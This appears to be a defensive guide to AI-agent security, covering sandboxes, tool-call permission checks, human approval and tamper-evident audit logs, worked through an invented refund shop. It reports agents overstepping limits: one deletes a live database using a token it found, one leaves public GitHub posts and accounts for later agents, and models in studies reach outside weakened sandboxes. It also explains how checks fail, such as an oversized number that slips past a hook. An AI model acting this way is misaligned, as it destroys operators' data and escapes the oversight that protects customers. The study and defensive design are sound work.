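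The documentation and the August account also differ on credentials. In its security overview, Microsoft says that a separate service issues a short-lived token to each tool's process, but also that tool code never handles tokens directly. The difference matters because malicious code in the process could steal a real token before it expires, whereas a handle would be of little use.

### Keeping test systems apart from live ones

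A test environment protects customers only if nothing in it can reach the live systems. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment when it deleted the live database, using a token it had found that worked on both. The label "staging" is only a written limit, so separation requires different credentials, different data and no network route between the two environments.

Agents can also have wider access in testing than in production. Microsoft recommends giving Azure SRE Agent access to a whole subscription only for development and testing, because a subscription can contain all of a customer's cloud resources. For production, it recommends limiting access to a single resource group, which is a smaller set of related resources. This is sensible as long as the test subscription contains no live resources.

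Test systems should also use addresses reserved for testing, such as those ending in ".test", which nobody can register on the public internet. In one of the incidents Anthropic describes where the internet connection had been left open, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, which made it harder for the model to tell what was part of the exercise.

The invented refund shop can give its test agent fictitious customers, the payment company's practice account, which moves no money, and a mail service that stores messages instead of sending them. Each needs its own credential. If the test agent used the live mail account, a trial with copied tickets could email real customers about a refund that never happened.

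### Limits on time and spending

An agent that meets an unexpected error may keep retrying, and every attempt costs money and sends more requests to other people's systems. The harness should therefore limit the tool calls, running time and model cost for each task, and keep the counters for these limits where the agent can't reset them.

A normal refund takes four tool calls. If the shop allows 20 calls, three minutes and $0.20 of model use per ticket, 1,000 tickets a day could cost at most $200. An attacker could still run up the bill by opening thousands of tickets, so the shop also needs a daily spending limit, perhaps $300. When the agent reaches a limit, the harness should pass the ticket to staff with a list of the steps already completed. Otherwise, they might pay a refund that the agent has already paid.

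Stopping a call doesn't necessarily undo it. If `issue_refund` takes too long and the harness stops waiting, the payment company may still issue the refund. A retry could then refund the customer twice, so the limit of one refund per order belongs in the payment code.

### Disposal after use

A reused environment can carry problems from one task into the next. Bin and colleagues note that persistent workspaces let an agent build on earlier work but can also spread its earlier mistakes. For a coding agent halfway through a week-long project, keeping the workspace is usually worth that risk. The refund agent has no reason to keep its workspace, since one customer's ticket has nothing to do with the next.

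According to Microsoft, Azure SRE Agent starts a new process for every tool call and ends that process, and everything it started, when the call finishes or times out. One call therefore cannot read settings or credentials left over from another. The agent's memory files persist between sessions, however, so ending a process would not have erased the customer's secret that the agent had saved in them.

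Deleting the environment also doesn't remove anything the agent has left elsewhere. In the UK test, one agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. AISI reports that later agents found and used them, and that it worked with GitHub to remove what remained. Without a record of where its agent had been, a company would have had little idea where to look.

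### How often models reach outside a sandbox

A sandbox may have a hole its builder missed, so it also matters what a model does when it finds one. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tested Claude models on routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help finish the work. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they then behaved badly far less often than earlier models.

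Simple measures at deployment reduced how often the models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. These included describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses. Written limits are therefore a useful second layer of protection, but they cannot replace a working boundary.

Figures for newer models are lower still. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. These results don't necessarily conflict with the "fifth to a third" in the Siren tests. Those tests counted how often models reached outside at all, while the lower figures count how often models used credentials or files they found there.

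The fall from 39% to 3.1% suggests that training can change this behaviour considerably within months. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the scenarios gave the model both a way out of the sandbox and a reason to use it. They are still a reason for organisations to keep useful credentials out of the sandbox, so that a model that escapes has none to use.

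### The refund agent's environment

The invented refund agent has four tools, none of which lets it run commands or write code, so a container is enough for now. If the shop later added a tool for running model-written code, it would need to run that code in a microVM and keep the harness and credentials outside it.

| Setting | Specification |
|---|---|
| Isolation | A new container for each ticket, with no command line and no code-running tool |
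| Readable files | The harness, the approved instructions and this ticket's attachments |
| Writable files | One temporary folder, limited to 100 MB |
| Network | The proxy only; it forwards requests to the model provider, the tool gateway and the log store, and refuses all others |
| Credentials | None in the container; the proxy and the gateway hold them |
| Testing | Separate accounts, credentials and fictitious customers, with no route to live systems |
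| Limits per ticket | 20 tool calls, three minutes and $0.20 of model use |
| Limit per day | $300 of model use across all tickets |
| Disposal | Save the log, then delete the container and its temporary folder |

The tool gateway connects to the warehouse company, the payment company and the mail service, so the container needs no direct route to any of them. The proxy also replaces any credential in a request to the model provider with the shop's own. Otherwise, malicious software in the container could use an attacker's account at the same provider to send customer data out through a permitted address.

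This environment still exposes customer data. The model provider receives the text of every ticket and the order details the agent looks up, and the warehouse company learns which orders customers complain about. Only contracts and shorter inputs can reduce the risk of those companies misusing the data. All the containers on one machine share its kernel, so a malicious photo from a customer could expose other tickets on that machine if it exploited a flaw in the image software and then another in the kernel.

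The agent can also make a bad decision with legitimate access. If a customer's email persuades it that an undamaged kettle arrived cracked, it sends an `issue_refund` request to a permitted destination, with a valid credential and within the time limit. The container, the proxy and the network rules all allow the request, and the shop pays up to $50.

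## Checking permissions when a tool is called

The shop's network rules can confirm that a request is going to the payment company, but not that this customer should get this refund. Checking each tool call comes closer to confirming the second. Before `issue_refund` runs, the harness sends a description of the proposed call to a policy decision point, a program that compares the call with the shop's rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". "Ask" means the call waits until a person approves or rejects it.

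Suppose that the customer with account 7731 reports a cracked kettle that cost $42, and the invented refund agent requests `issue_refund` for order 10513. The decision point works through six questions:

1. Who is calling? The credential belongs to the refund agent and has not expired.
2. For whom? The harness has attached account 7731 and the ticket number, and the model cannot change either.
3. Which policy applies? The current rules for the refund agent let it call four tools, including `issue_refund`.
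4. Are the arguments allowed? The order belongs to account 7731, nobody has refunded it yet, and the customer paid at least $42.
5. What has the agent already done? It looked up this order while handling this ticket.
6. Does a person need to see it? Not for a refund of $50 or less.

The answer is allow. Small changes to the call lead to other answers:

| Change | Answer |
|---|---|
| The order cost $80, and the agent requests all of it | Ask |
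| The order belongs to another account | Deny |
| The agent has not looked up the order | Deny, with a message to look it up first |
| The credential has expired | Deny |
| The decision point does not respond | Deny |

Under the last row, a broken decision point stops all refunds. IMDA recommends refusing by default when the approval system fails, and Kaptein and colleagues consider this the only acceptable default where regulators require guarantees. The payment code also enforces the refund caps, so a badly written rule cannot authorise a payment above them.

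### Identity, delegation and expiry

The first question has a useful answer only if each agent has its own identity. If the refund agent shared an account with an agent that answers delivery questions, the shop could not tell which one had made a call, or suspend one without the other. IMDA recommends a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically, so that no other program can impersonate the agent by using its name. A person, a department or a supervising agent should be accountable for each identity, and a central system should issue and track them all.

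Permissions should also expire. IMDA suggests limiting them to a set period or a session and preventing agents from passing them on. The refund agent's permission to act on a ticket could end at the ticket's three-minute time limit. A stolen credential would then work for at most three minutes, unlike the long-lived token that PocketOS's agent found.

IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more rights than they have themselves. Otherwise, they could use the agent to get around the organisation's access controls. For example, an employee who is not allowed to open salary records could ask an agent with access to retrieve them.

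The rule is harder to apply to the refund agent, because customers cannot issue refunds to themselves. When the agent looks up an order, it acts for the customer and should see only what that customer could see. When it issues a refund, it acts for the shop, under authority from the head of customer service, who cannot grant more authority than their own job allows. IMDA recommends recording the capacity in which an agent acts, and here the two capacities carry different rights. It notes that existing systems typically assume fixed permissions and a single individual, which causes difficulty when an agent serves several people or starts other agents.

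#### Terminal 3's payroll agent

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells data-privacy infrastructure, limits its own payroll agent's authority to one monthly pay cycle. IMDA describes the arrangement. Before each cycle, the human resources director issues a signed credential that specifies:

- which employee records the agent can access;
- the government-mandated contribution rates;
- the limits and eligible categories for expense claims;
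- the most that the combined bank transfer can come to, set at base salaries plus a margin.

Every action passes through a trusted execution environment, a protected area of hardware that checks the action against the credential and blocks it if the credential does not permit it. Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay inside that area. The agent works with meaningless reference codes instead, so a prompt injection cannot make it reveal bank details it never received.

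The hardware enforces whatever the director signed, including mistakes. The ceiling on the transfer catches only errors that push the total above it. Suppose base salaries come to $400,000 and the director adds 5%, for a ceiling of $420,000. If genuine expenses are $8,000, another $12,000 in wrong payments would still fit. The ceiling would also miss a swap of two employees' pay, because the total would stay the same. The case shows how to define narrow authority, but not how much loss it prevents, because IMDA does not report how many actions the hardware has blocked.

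### Four places to put the check

An organisation can check tool calls inside the agent's own code, at an MCP gateway, at a proxy on the agent's network connection, or in a hook that a coding agent runs before each call. The location affects what the check can inspect and which calls can bypass it.

| Location | What it sees | What it can miss | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's code | All arguments and the tool's definition | Calls from code the agent writes to avoid the check | 39.5 ms |
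| MCP gateway | The tool's name and arguments | Tools that do not go through the gateway | 91.8 ms |
| Network proxy | The destination and the main fields of the request | Actions on the agent's own machine, such as deleting a file | 54.7 ms |
| Hook | The tool's name and input, as the coding agent reports them | What a command does once the hook has allowed it | 43.9 ms |

In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) measured these times on one laptop. Even the slowest check would add only about 0.37 seconds to a refund ticket with four calls, so speed is a poor reason to choose one location over another.

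Shaw mainly wanted to know whether one policy would produce the same decisions at all four locations. The tested system, Oathpost, sends calls from every location to the same decision point. Shaw invented 1,540 calls, including 1,360 generated to test awkward inputs such as enormous numbers and unusual spellings of network addresses. Shaw sent each call through every location that could carry it, then compared the decision, the result of each rule and the log entry with those from the check in the agent's code.

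The 1,865 comparisons showed no differences. In five other cases, the hook never consulted the decision point. Counting those as disagreements gives a rate of 5 in 1,870, or 0.27%.

All five calls contained a whole number of 2^53 (about 9 quadrillion) or more, positive or negative. The hook's size-checking software could not process such numbers and treated the error as if the call were too large. If the session was set to refuse calls when the check failed, the hook refused the call without recording a decision. Under Oathpost's default setting, the hook returned no answer and left the call to the coding agent's own permission rules. An attacker who got the agent to add one enormous number to a call could therefore bypass the policy. The shop can prevent this by making its tools reject any argument outside a strict format.

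The low rate offers only limited reassurance. Agreement is easiest when every location consults the same decision point, and a company that writes separate rules in four products can't expect the same agreement. Shaw also built both the system and its tests. Most importantly, many calls could not be compared, because the gateway could not carry 78% of them in this test, the hook 77% and the proxy 24%. Most of the gap at the gateway and the hook came from how Shaw's test software drove them, but some limits were real. For example, none of the three could pass on a credential's expiry time, so whatever accepts the credential has to enforce the expiry.

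A rule can also be listed as active but never apply. When a call reached the decision point without a destination, Oathpost marked any list of permitted destinations as "not applicable" and allowed the call. The shop should therefore test every rule by sending a forbidden call through each location it uses and confirming that the call is refused.

The gateway is the natural place to check permissions for the invented refund agent, because all its tool calls go through the gateway and the agent can't write code to bypass it. A coding agent needs at least two checks, such as a hook that checks the commands it proposes and a proxy that checks what those commands send out.

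### When each call is harmless but the sequence is not

Ordinary access control judges one action at a time, so it has no rule against reading customer data and then emailing it out.

Kaptein and colleagues express the missing rule as a function:

`π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1`

Here `A` is the agent's identity and registered details, `P` is the list of steps it has completed on this task, `s*` is the step it proposes next, and `Σ` is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that `s*` would break the policy. Access control is the special case that uses only `A` and the type of action, and returns 0 if the action is on the agent's list of allowed actions and 1 if not. Instructions in a prompt make some sequences of steps less likely, but they are not a case of the function because no software evaluates the next step.

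One example policy covers data leaks. It gives each source of data a sensitivity rating. When the agent proposes to send something outside the company, the policy scores the action by dividing the highest rating among the sources the agent has accessed by the top of the scale. Suppose order records rate 3 out of 5. An email to a customer would score 0 ÷ 5 = 0 before the agent reads any data and 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 after it reads an order. The software can store the highest rating so far, so it doesn't have to reread the whole history to calculate the score.

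When several policies apply, the model combines their scores:

`v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…`

If a second policy scores 0.5, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The organisation sets thresholds for letting the step pass, steering the agent (for example, by adding a hint or asking a person) or blocking the task.

Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can turn many low scores into a high one. Twenty policies that each score 0.05 combine to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, so a large set of rules can block a step that no single rule would. The multiplication also assumes that the policies measure independent risks, so two rules about customer data would count much the same risk twice. The paper reports no experiments. In the software it describes, the scores indicate severity and nobody has calibrated them against real violations, so 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of a violation.

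Applied directly to the refund agent, the data-leak policy would be useless. Every normal ticket involves reading an order and then sending a reply, so all 1,000 tickets a day would score 0.6. The shop needs yes-or-no rules that fit the job:

- `issue_refund` can run only after `look_up_order` has returned the same order for this ticket.
- `send_template_reply` can announce a refund only after the payment has gone through.
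- A reply can mention only orders from the account that opened the ticket.

Requiring tool calls to follow a fixed order blocked many ordinary tasks in Shavit's experiment, but those tasks varied widely. A fixed order may suit refunds better, because they follow nearly the same steps every time.

Some harmful sequences span several tickets. A dishonest customer with 12 orders of $45 each could claim that all 12 arrived broken. Every claim would stay below $50, so the agent would pay 12 × $45 = $540 without a person seeing any of them. To stop this, the shop needs the shared record `Σ`, which it can use to keep a running total for each account and send further claims to staff once the total passes $100 in a month.

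### Approval rules in CodeBuddy and GitLab

Human approval is often the fallback for cases the other rules cannot settle. Kaptein and colleagues argue that it is only one more step a policy can require, and that the hard part is deciding when to ask and what to show the reviewer. Two commercial products have fairly similar defaults.

CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, asks according to the type of action, as IMDA describes:

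| Action | Default |
|---|---|
| Read a file or list a folder | No approval |
| Edit a file | Approval, valid for the current session |
| Run a command on the machine | Approval, permanent for that project or command |
| Fetch something from the web | Approval |
| Call an MCP tool | Allow, ask or deny, according to rules; a new server also needs a trust check |

Users and organisations can loosen or tighten these defaults for each project. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language, and asks for approval again if a command looks suspicious, even if it resembles one the user has already approved. In IMDA's example, a developer approves a command that fetches documentation, and a later version of the command also writes an unexpected file.

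Permanent approval of commands is the weakest of these defaults. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. If the agent later edits the script, the approval still applies and the command runs the new code.

Organisations can also add deny rules. According to CodeBuddy's *Permission Rules*, these apply in every mode the user can choose, including `bypassPermissions`. However, CodeBuddy's guide for developers who build on the product describes that mode as skipping all permission checks. A company should therefore test a deny rule in that mode before relying on it.

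GitLab gives administrators three modes for each tool. Under Always Allow, the tool runs without a prompt. Under Always Ask, the user sees the tool's name and a description of the action, then clicks Approve or Reject. Under Always Deny, GitLab hides the tool from the model. By default, read-only tools run without approval, while tools that write or delete need it. A project can tighten the rules it inherits from its group but can't loosen them. If the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools.

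The feature is still in beta, and its documentation is contradictory about tools without a rule. In the table of defaults, writing and deleting require approval, but according to a later sentence, every tool without a rule is set to Always Allow. Administrators should therefore set the mode of each dangerous tool explicitly.

Rejecting a tool call in GitLab blocks only that call, and the agent may then try another approach. This is helpful if the user disliked a detail but dangerous if the user objected to the whole idea. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting users say which they mean. For the refund agent, a rejected refund should block all further payments on that order until staff reopen it.

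### How carefully people review requests

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely. The paper also cites a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among Claude Code users. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval.

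*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than others. This casts some doubt on awareness training as a remedy, although heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. Both surveys relied on volunteers' accounts of their own behavior, so the true figures could well be worse.

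*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the permission request did not make clear what the command would do. These figures cover only reported failures, so they don't show how often such problems occur in ordinary use.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. A second reviewed only those that a model referred to them. A third began by setting its own rules (allow, ask or never) for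 four kinds of action.

| | Approve everything | Model refers some | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent setting rules and answering requests | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules were the worst protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Yan's study does not establish why, because the designs differed in several ways and some people were not randomly assigned to the third group. The difference from the second group was also too uncertain to be reliable after statistical correction.

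Fatigue is not a convincing explanation for these results, since sessions averaged about 11 minutes and nobody had to answer more than 18 requests. In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to a person, and people approved nearly half of them. Some participants may have wanted a $12 travel insurance policy they had not asked for, but the result suggests that fresh reviewers also approve plausible requests, so fewer prompts will not be enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a related problem among 36 people who oversaw agents. They ran tests and inspected results but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on tasks where people tended to find the defect as on tasks where they did not.

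### Replies to approval fatigue

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than people can review. The obvious reply is to ask less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled why this could improve safety as well as save time. The model assumes a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to some number of requests, `C`, and then gets steadily less reliable:

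`reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − C))`, once requests pass `C`

With `C` at 25, the reviewer is 50% reliable by the 50th request and reaches the floor of 20% at the 65th. In Turan's simulation of 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer saw everything, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful request among dozens of dull ones.

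The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and Turan did not test any people. The simulation shows that reviewing more can backfire, but an organisation can't use it to find its own limit.

Another response, used in Claude Code's auto mode, is to have a second model review actions before they run, in place of the user. Claude Code used to ask about every file change and command by default, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that some developers therefore switched off the checks altogether. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode is now the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

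Repetitive review doesn't make a model less careful, but a model can still be wrong. In Yan's experiment, the reviewing model referred every unrequested action to a person, but only 3 of the 11 legitimate ones. Turan had a small Claude model score actions chosen to be difficult, including some disguised attacks. To catch every dangerous action, it had to refer nearly every safe one too. Model review therefore seems reasonable for routine work in a sandbox, but it is a weaker basis for approving payments when the agent reads material written by strangers.

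Better requests should also help. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and a written justification for high-risk decisions. The facts in a request should come from the organisation's records wherever possible, because a prompt injection that has corrupted the agent's action can also corrupt any explanation the agent writes.

### The refund shop's approval queue

The agent in this invented example makes four calls on each of 1,000 tickets a day. If staff spent 15 seconds approving each of the 4,000 calls, the work would take 16.7 hours a day, or about two full-time jobs. Fifteen seconds is also too short to open a customer's photo and compare it with the order, so staff would be approving calls without making that check.

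Suppose that 8% of tickets involve refunds above $50. If only those need approval, staff review 80 requests a day, which takes 2 hours 40 minutes at two minutes each. They spend about a sixth as much time in total, but eight times as long on each request. However, no person sees the smaller refunds before the shop pays them, so those have a daily cap.

Even 80 requests may be too many for one person. With Turan's `C` of 25, a lone reviewer would be only 20% reliable for the last 16. Four people reviewing 20 requests each would stay within the limit, and each would need 40 minutes. The true limit for refund claims is unknown, but dividing the queue adds little work.

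Each request shows the amount, the order, the customer's photo and any earlier refunds, all taken from the shop's own systems. The ticket's container cannot stay open while the request awaits approval, so the harness saves the proposed call and ends the run. When somebody approves the refund, the decision point checks it again in case a colleague has already paid. It then issues a permission that covers only that order and amount and expires within minutes. If an attacker floods the queue with large claims, the extra requests wait until the next day and are never approved automatically.

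IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because few rejections may mean people are approving without reading. Few rejections may also mean the agent is usually right. If the shop's staff reject 3 of 80 requests, either could be true. The shop can find out by adding a few fictitious claims with obvious flaws, such as a photo of a toaster for a kettle order, and counting how many staff approve.

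## Keeping records that show what happened

The shop's reviewers spend two minutes on each claim above $50, but a customer may dispute a decision months later, when the reviewer has forgotten it and the ticket's container no longer exists. The shop can then rely only on what its software recorded at the time.

Most software already keeps a log for debugging, a running list of events that helps a developer work out why a program failed. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, distinguishes this from an audit record, which is evidence for an auditor, a regulator or an investigator. The two differ in four ways:

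| | Debugging log | Audit record |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Whatever each developer chose to write | The same fields every time |
| Coverage | Events a developer thought worth logging | One record for every decision, including whether each control carried it out |
| Alteration | Nobody can tell whether an entry has changed | Anyone can detect a change |
| Missing entries | A gap may look as if nothing happened | The remaining records show what is missing and limit what could have happened |

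The last property is the hardest to achieve. Suppose the invented shop loses the record of a payment but still has the record of the permission for it, which covered one order and $42. An investigator can't tell whether the agent paid, but knows that this permission allowed no more than $42. This works only if each record makes sense by itself and identifies the records before and after it. Tallam tested the idea on 1,000 synthetic workflows with some records removed, and the reconstruction never ruled out an action that had happened. That supports the design, but the test used a reference implementation, not a working business.

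A debugging log is enough if only the shop's own developers need to believe it. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that an ordinary log is weak evidence in a dispute because the party whose behaviour is in question writes, stores and displays it.

### A disputed refund

Suppose a customer bought a $38 kettle from the invented shop on 28 August and asked to return it on 17 September. The agent refused, and on 3 November the customer complains. Orders from before 1 September kept the old 30-day returns period, so the agent should have paid. Staff open the record of the call that sent the refusal:

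| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and ticket | 17 September, 10:14:09; ticket 88213 |
| Agent | Refund agent, credential 5f02 |
| User | Account 5208 |
| Model | Model X, version of 4 August |
| Instructions | System prompt 31 (fingerprint `9ac4…`); returns policy 4 (fingerprint `e17b…`) |
| Tool definition | `send_template_reply`, version 6 |
| Arguments | Template "Returns period has ended"; order 10466 |
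| Result | Message sent to the ticket's sender |
| Policy decision | Allow, under version 12 of the permission rules |
| Approver | None required |
| Runtime environment | Container image 54, harness 2.8 |
| Linked record | The `look_up_order` call before this one |

They then trace the cause:

1. The linked record shows that `look_up_order` returned the correct order date, 28 August.
2. The system prompt and the tool definition match the approved versions.
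3. The model received version 4 of the returns policy, which allows 14 days. An order from August called for version 3.
4. Until 10 September, when the shop installed harness 2.8, August orders did get version 3. The new harness chose the policy by the date of the ticket instead of the date of the order.

The model had correctly applied the wrong policy. The shop pays the $38, repairs the harness before its next policy change, and searches for other August orders that the agent refused within 30 days. It finds 26 customers, most of whom never complained.

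Without the "Instructions" entry, staff can still see that the refusal was wrong and find the other customers by comparing dates, but they cannot tell why it happened. The harness may have supplied the 14-day policy, or it may have supplied the 30-day policy and the model miscounted. Staff need to know which, because they would repair the harness in the first case and use ordinary code to count the days in the second. Running the ticket again in November would not tell them, because the software may have changed and a model can give different answers to the same input.

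### The rules in force at the time

Permission rules and tool definitions change too, so a record has to identify the versions that applied. Suppose the shop lowers its approval limit from $50 to $30 in November. An auditor who checked a $42 refund from October against the new limit would wrongly conclude that it had skipped a required approval. Or suppose the `amount` argument of `issue_refund` was in dollars up to version 4 and in cents from version 5. Without the version number, a recorded amount of 4200 could mean $4,200 or $42.

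Sulpovar and colleagues give the example of an agent that approves a vendor under a risk policy the company had replaced long before. When an auditor questions the approval six months later, no record shows which version of the policy the agent read.

Oswal and Cadeddu keep every version of an action's definition unchanged, and each record refers to the version that applied. Their companion paper, *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026), adds that the agent's side must not be able to supply this reference. Otherwise, it might cite a harmless definition for a harmful action, and nobody could later tell the false reference from a true one. The server therefore fills in the reference from its own list and rejects any request that includes one.

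Tallam also wants the record to include the clauses behind a decision, so that an auditor can apply the same rules to the same facts and get the same answer. This check works for ordinary code but not for the model's own choices.

### What agents log in practice

There is little direct evidence of what companies' agents record. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and compared 16 approaches to logging. The approaches commonly recorded inputs, results and measurements such as time and cost. Fewer recorded the agent's reasoning or the permissions behind an action, partly because software can observe a tool call directly but somebody has to deliberately attach the permission to it. Records of what passed between agents were also patchy. Most of these are research systems, so they are only a rough guide to commercial practice. The paper also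 cites a Deloitte survey in which 21% of companies reported a mature governance model for autonomous agents, but that figure covers governance in general.

Even a system built to produce evidence can omit important information. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that their system, which runs in a few private pilots, does not establish which model, tool descriptions or software versions an agent was using. If an attacker replaced one of those components, the records would still look normal.

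#### OpenTelemetry's unfinished conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open project that defines common formats for records of what software does, so that products from different suppliers can use the same names for the same things. IMDA suggests it for tracing agents' tool calls. OpenTelemetry is still developing its conventions for generative AI. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release there. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents write the code that produces the records and engineers review it.

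A company may need its records years later, but field names can change while the conventions are unfinished. Greptime (2026) reports that version 1.37 of the conventions replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the old name would miss newer records. OpenTelemetry also tells makers of existing software not to switch versions by default, so two products in one company may use different names. Each record should therefore include the version of the conventions it follows.

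The defaults in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* suit debugging better than keeping evidence. The conventions include fields for the agent's version, the model requested and the model that responded, whose name may be more specific. Software records the instructions and messages only if the operator opts in, partly because they may contain personal data. The conventions also advise against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. A company that kept these defaults would lack the entry that explained the kettle refusal.

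A fingerprint avoids both problems, because it is short and the shop's standing instructions contain no customer data. The shop would have to add a custom field for it. As of April 2026, the fields for a call to an agent also did not include the policy decision or the approver.

The conventions also identify fields that software can use for sampling, or keeping only some of the events. Sampling is reasonable for finding slow tool calls, but the shop can't discard refund records, because it doesn't know which refunds customers will dispute.

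### How a hash chain exposes changes

The shop can protect its log with a hash chain, like the one ContextNest uses for the versions of a document. The shop's log store would build and check it as follows:

1. It calculates a SHA-256 hash of each record together with the previous record's hash. The first record uses a fixed starting value instead.
2. It signs each record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can create one.
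3. Every evening, it sends the latest hash to somebody outside the shop, such as its accountant.
4. To check the log, a separate program recalculates all the hashes in order, verifies the signatures and looks for the accountant's copy at the right place in the chain.

Suppose an employee changes "returns policy 4" to "returns policy 3" in the kettle record to hide the shop's mistake. This breaks the chain from that record onwards. The employee could recalculate the hashes, but would also need the secret key to sign the altered records. Even with the key, the new chain would not match the accountant's copies.

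Those copies are essential because, as Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge, an operator with access to the database and the signing key could rewrite the whole history and sign it again, and only somebody with an earlier copy could prove the change. Their system lets customers export the records and check them with a program that doesn't rely on the vendor. But the outside copies can't protect the newest records. If the employee deletes the day's last record before the evening, the remaining chain still passes every check.

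Signing takes time, so if the shop signs each record before allowing the action, simultaneous tickets have to wait their turn to be added to the chain. Signing just after allowing the action is faster, but leaves the newest records unprotected until they are signed.

#### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain protects only the records it contains. If a refund goes through a route that skips the gateway, the log has no record of it and the chain has no gap. The shop can detect this by comparing its log with an independent source, such as the payment company's statement. If the statement lists 412 refunds for a day and the log has 411, staff know that one is missing from the log.

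An exported file can also leave out half the month even though every record in it is valid. Oswal and Cadeddu's export once got this wrong, and they now require it to mark a file as incomplete whenever the software cannot determine whether anything is missing.

The checking program can also fail. One of their checkers verified nothing for fifty days while its status still read "ready", because the status depended on the absence of errors and the program couldn't find errors without checking anything. The shop could test its own checker every week by running it on a copy of the log that contains one deliberate change.

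#### Reasoning in the log

A signed record also can't prove that the model's stated reasoning was its real reason, because it shows only that the model produced that text and that nobody has changed it since. PocketOS's agent, for example, wrote its "confession" after it had deleted the database.

Logged reasoning can still help developers. IMDA describes a test by Google and Singapore government agencies in which an agent helped people apply for social assistance. The agent often included personal details that the application did not need. In its logged reasoning, it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had received. Developers could use this to write more specific instructions and test whether the behaviour changed.

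When a log doesn't contain an agent's reasoning, some analysis software infers it from the agent's inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues note that inferred reasoning is further removed from the evidence than text the agent produced itself, so a record should label the two differently.

### Storage outside the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can hide its mistakes, and so can an attacker who controls the agent. IMDA recommends making it impossible to delete records of an agent's failures. The shop's log store should therefore accept new entries from the ticket's container but refuse all changes and deletions.

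A compromised container can still send false entries, so where possible the shop should get each fact from a program outside the container. Tool calls and their results pass through the gateway, which can record them. Every request to the model provider passes through the proxy, so the proxy can calculate the instruction fingerprint itself. Wang and colleagues found that most systems log from inside the agent's software, where more context is available, and that only a few combine this with observation from outside.

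The gateway should also write one entry before each call and another after it. If the gateway crashes while `issue_refund` is running, the first entry shows that the agent may have issued a refund, and staff can check with the payment company. If the gateway wrote an entry only after the call, they would have no record of the attempt.

### Alerts

A log that nobody reads helps only after a complaint. IMDA suggests alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls, with a response that fits the risk. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones may require stopping the agent until a person has looked. It also mentions statistical detection of unusual behaviour, and agents that monitor other agents. The invented shop starts with five simple rules:

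| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The gateway refuses a lookup of another account's order | Staff review it the next morning |
| The same account causes five such refusals in an hour | The harness sends that account's tickets to staff |
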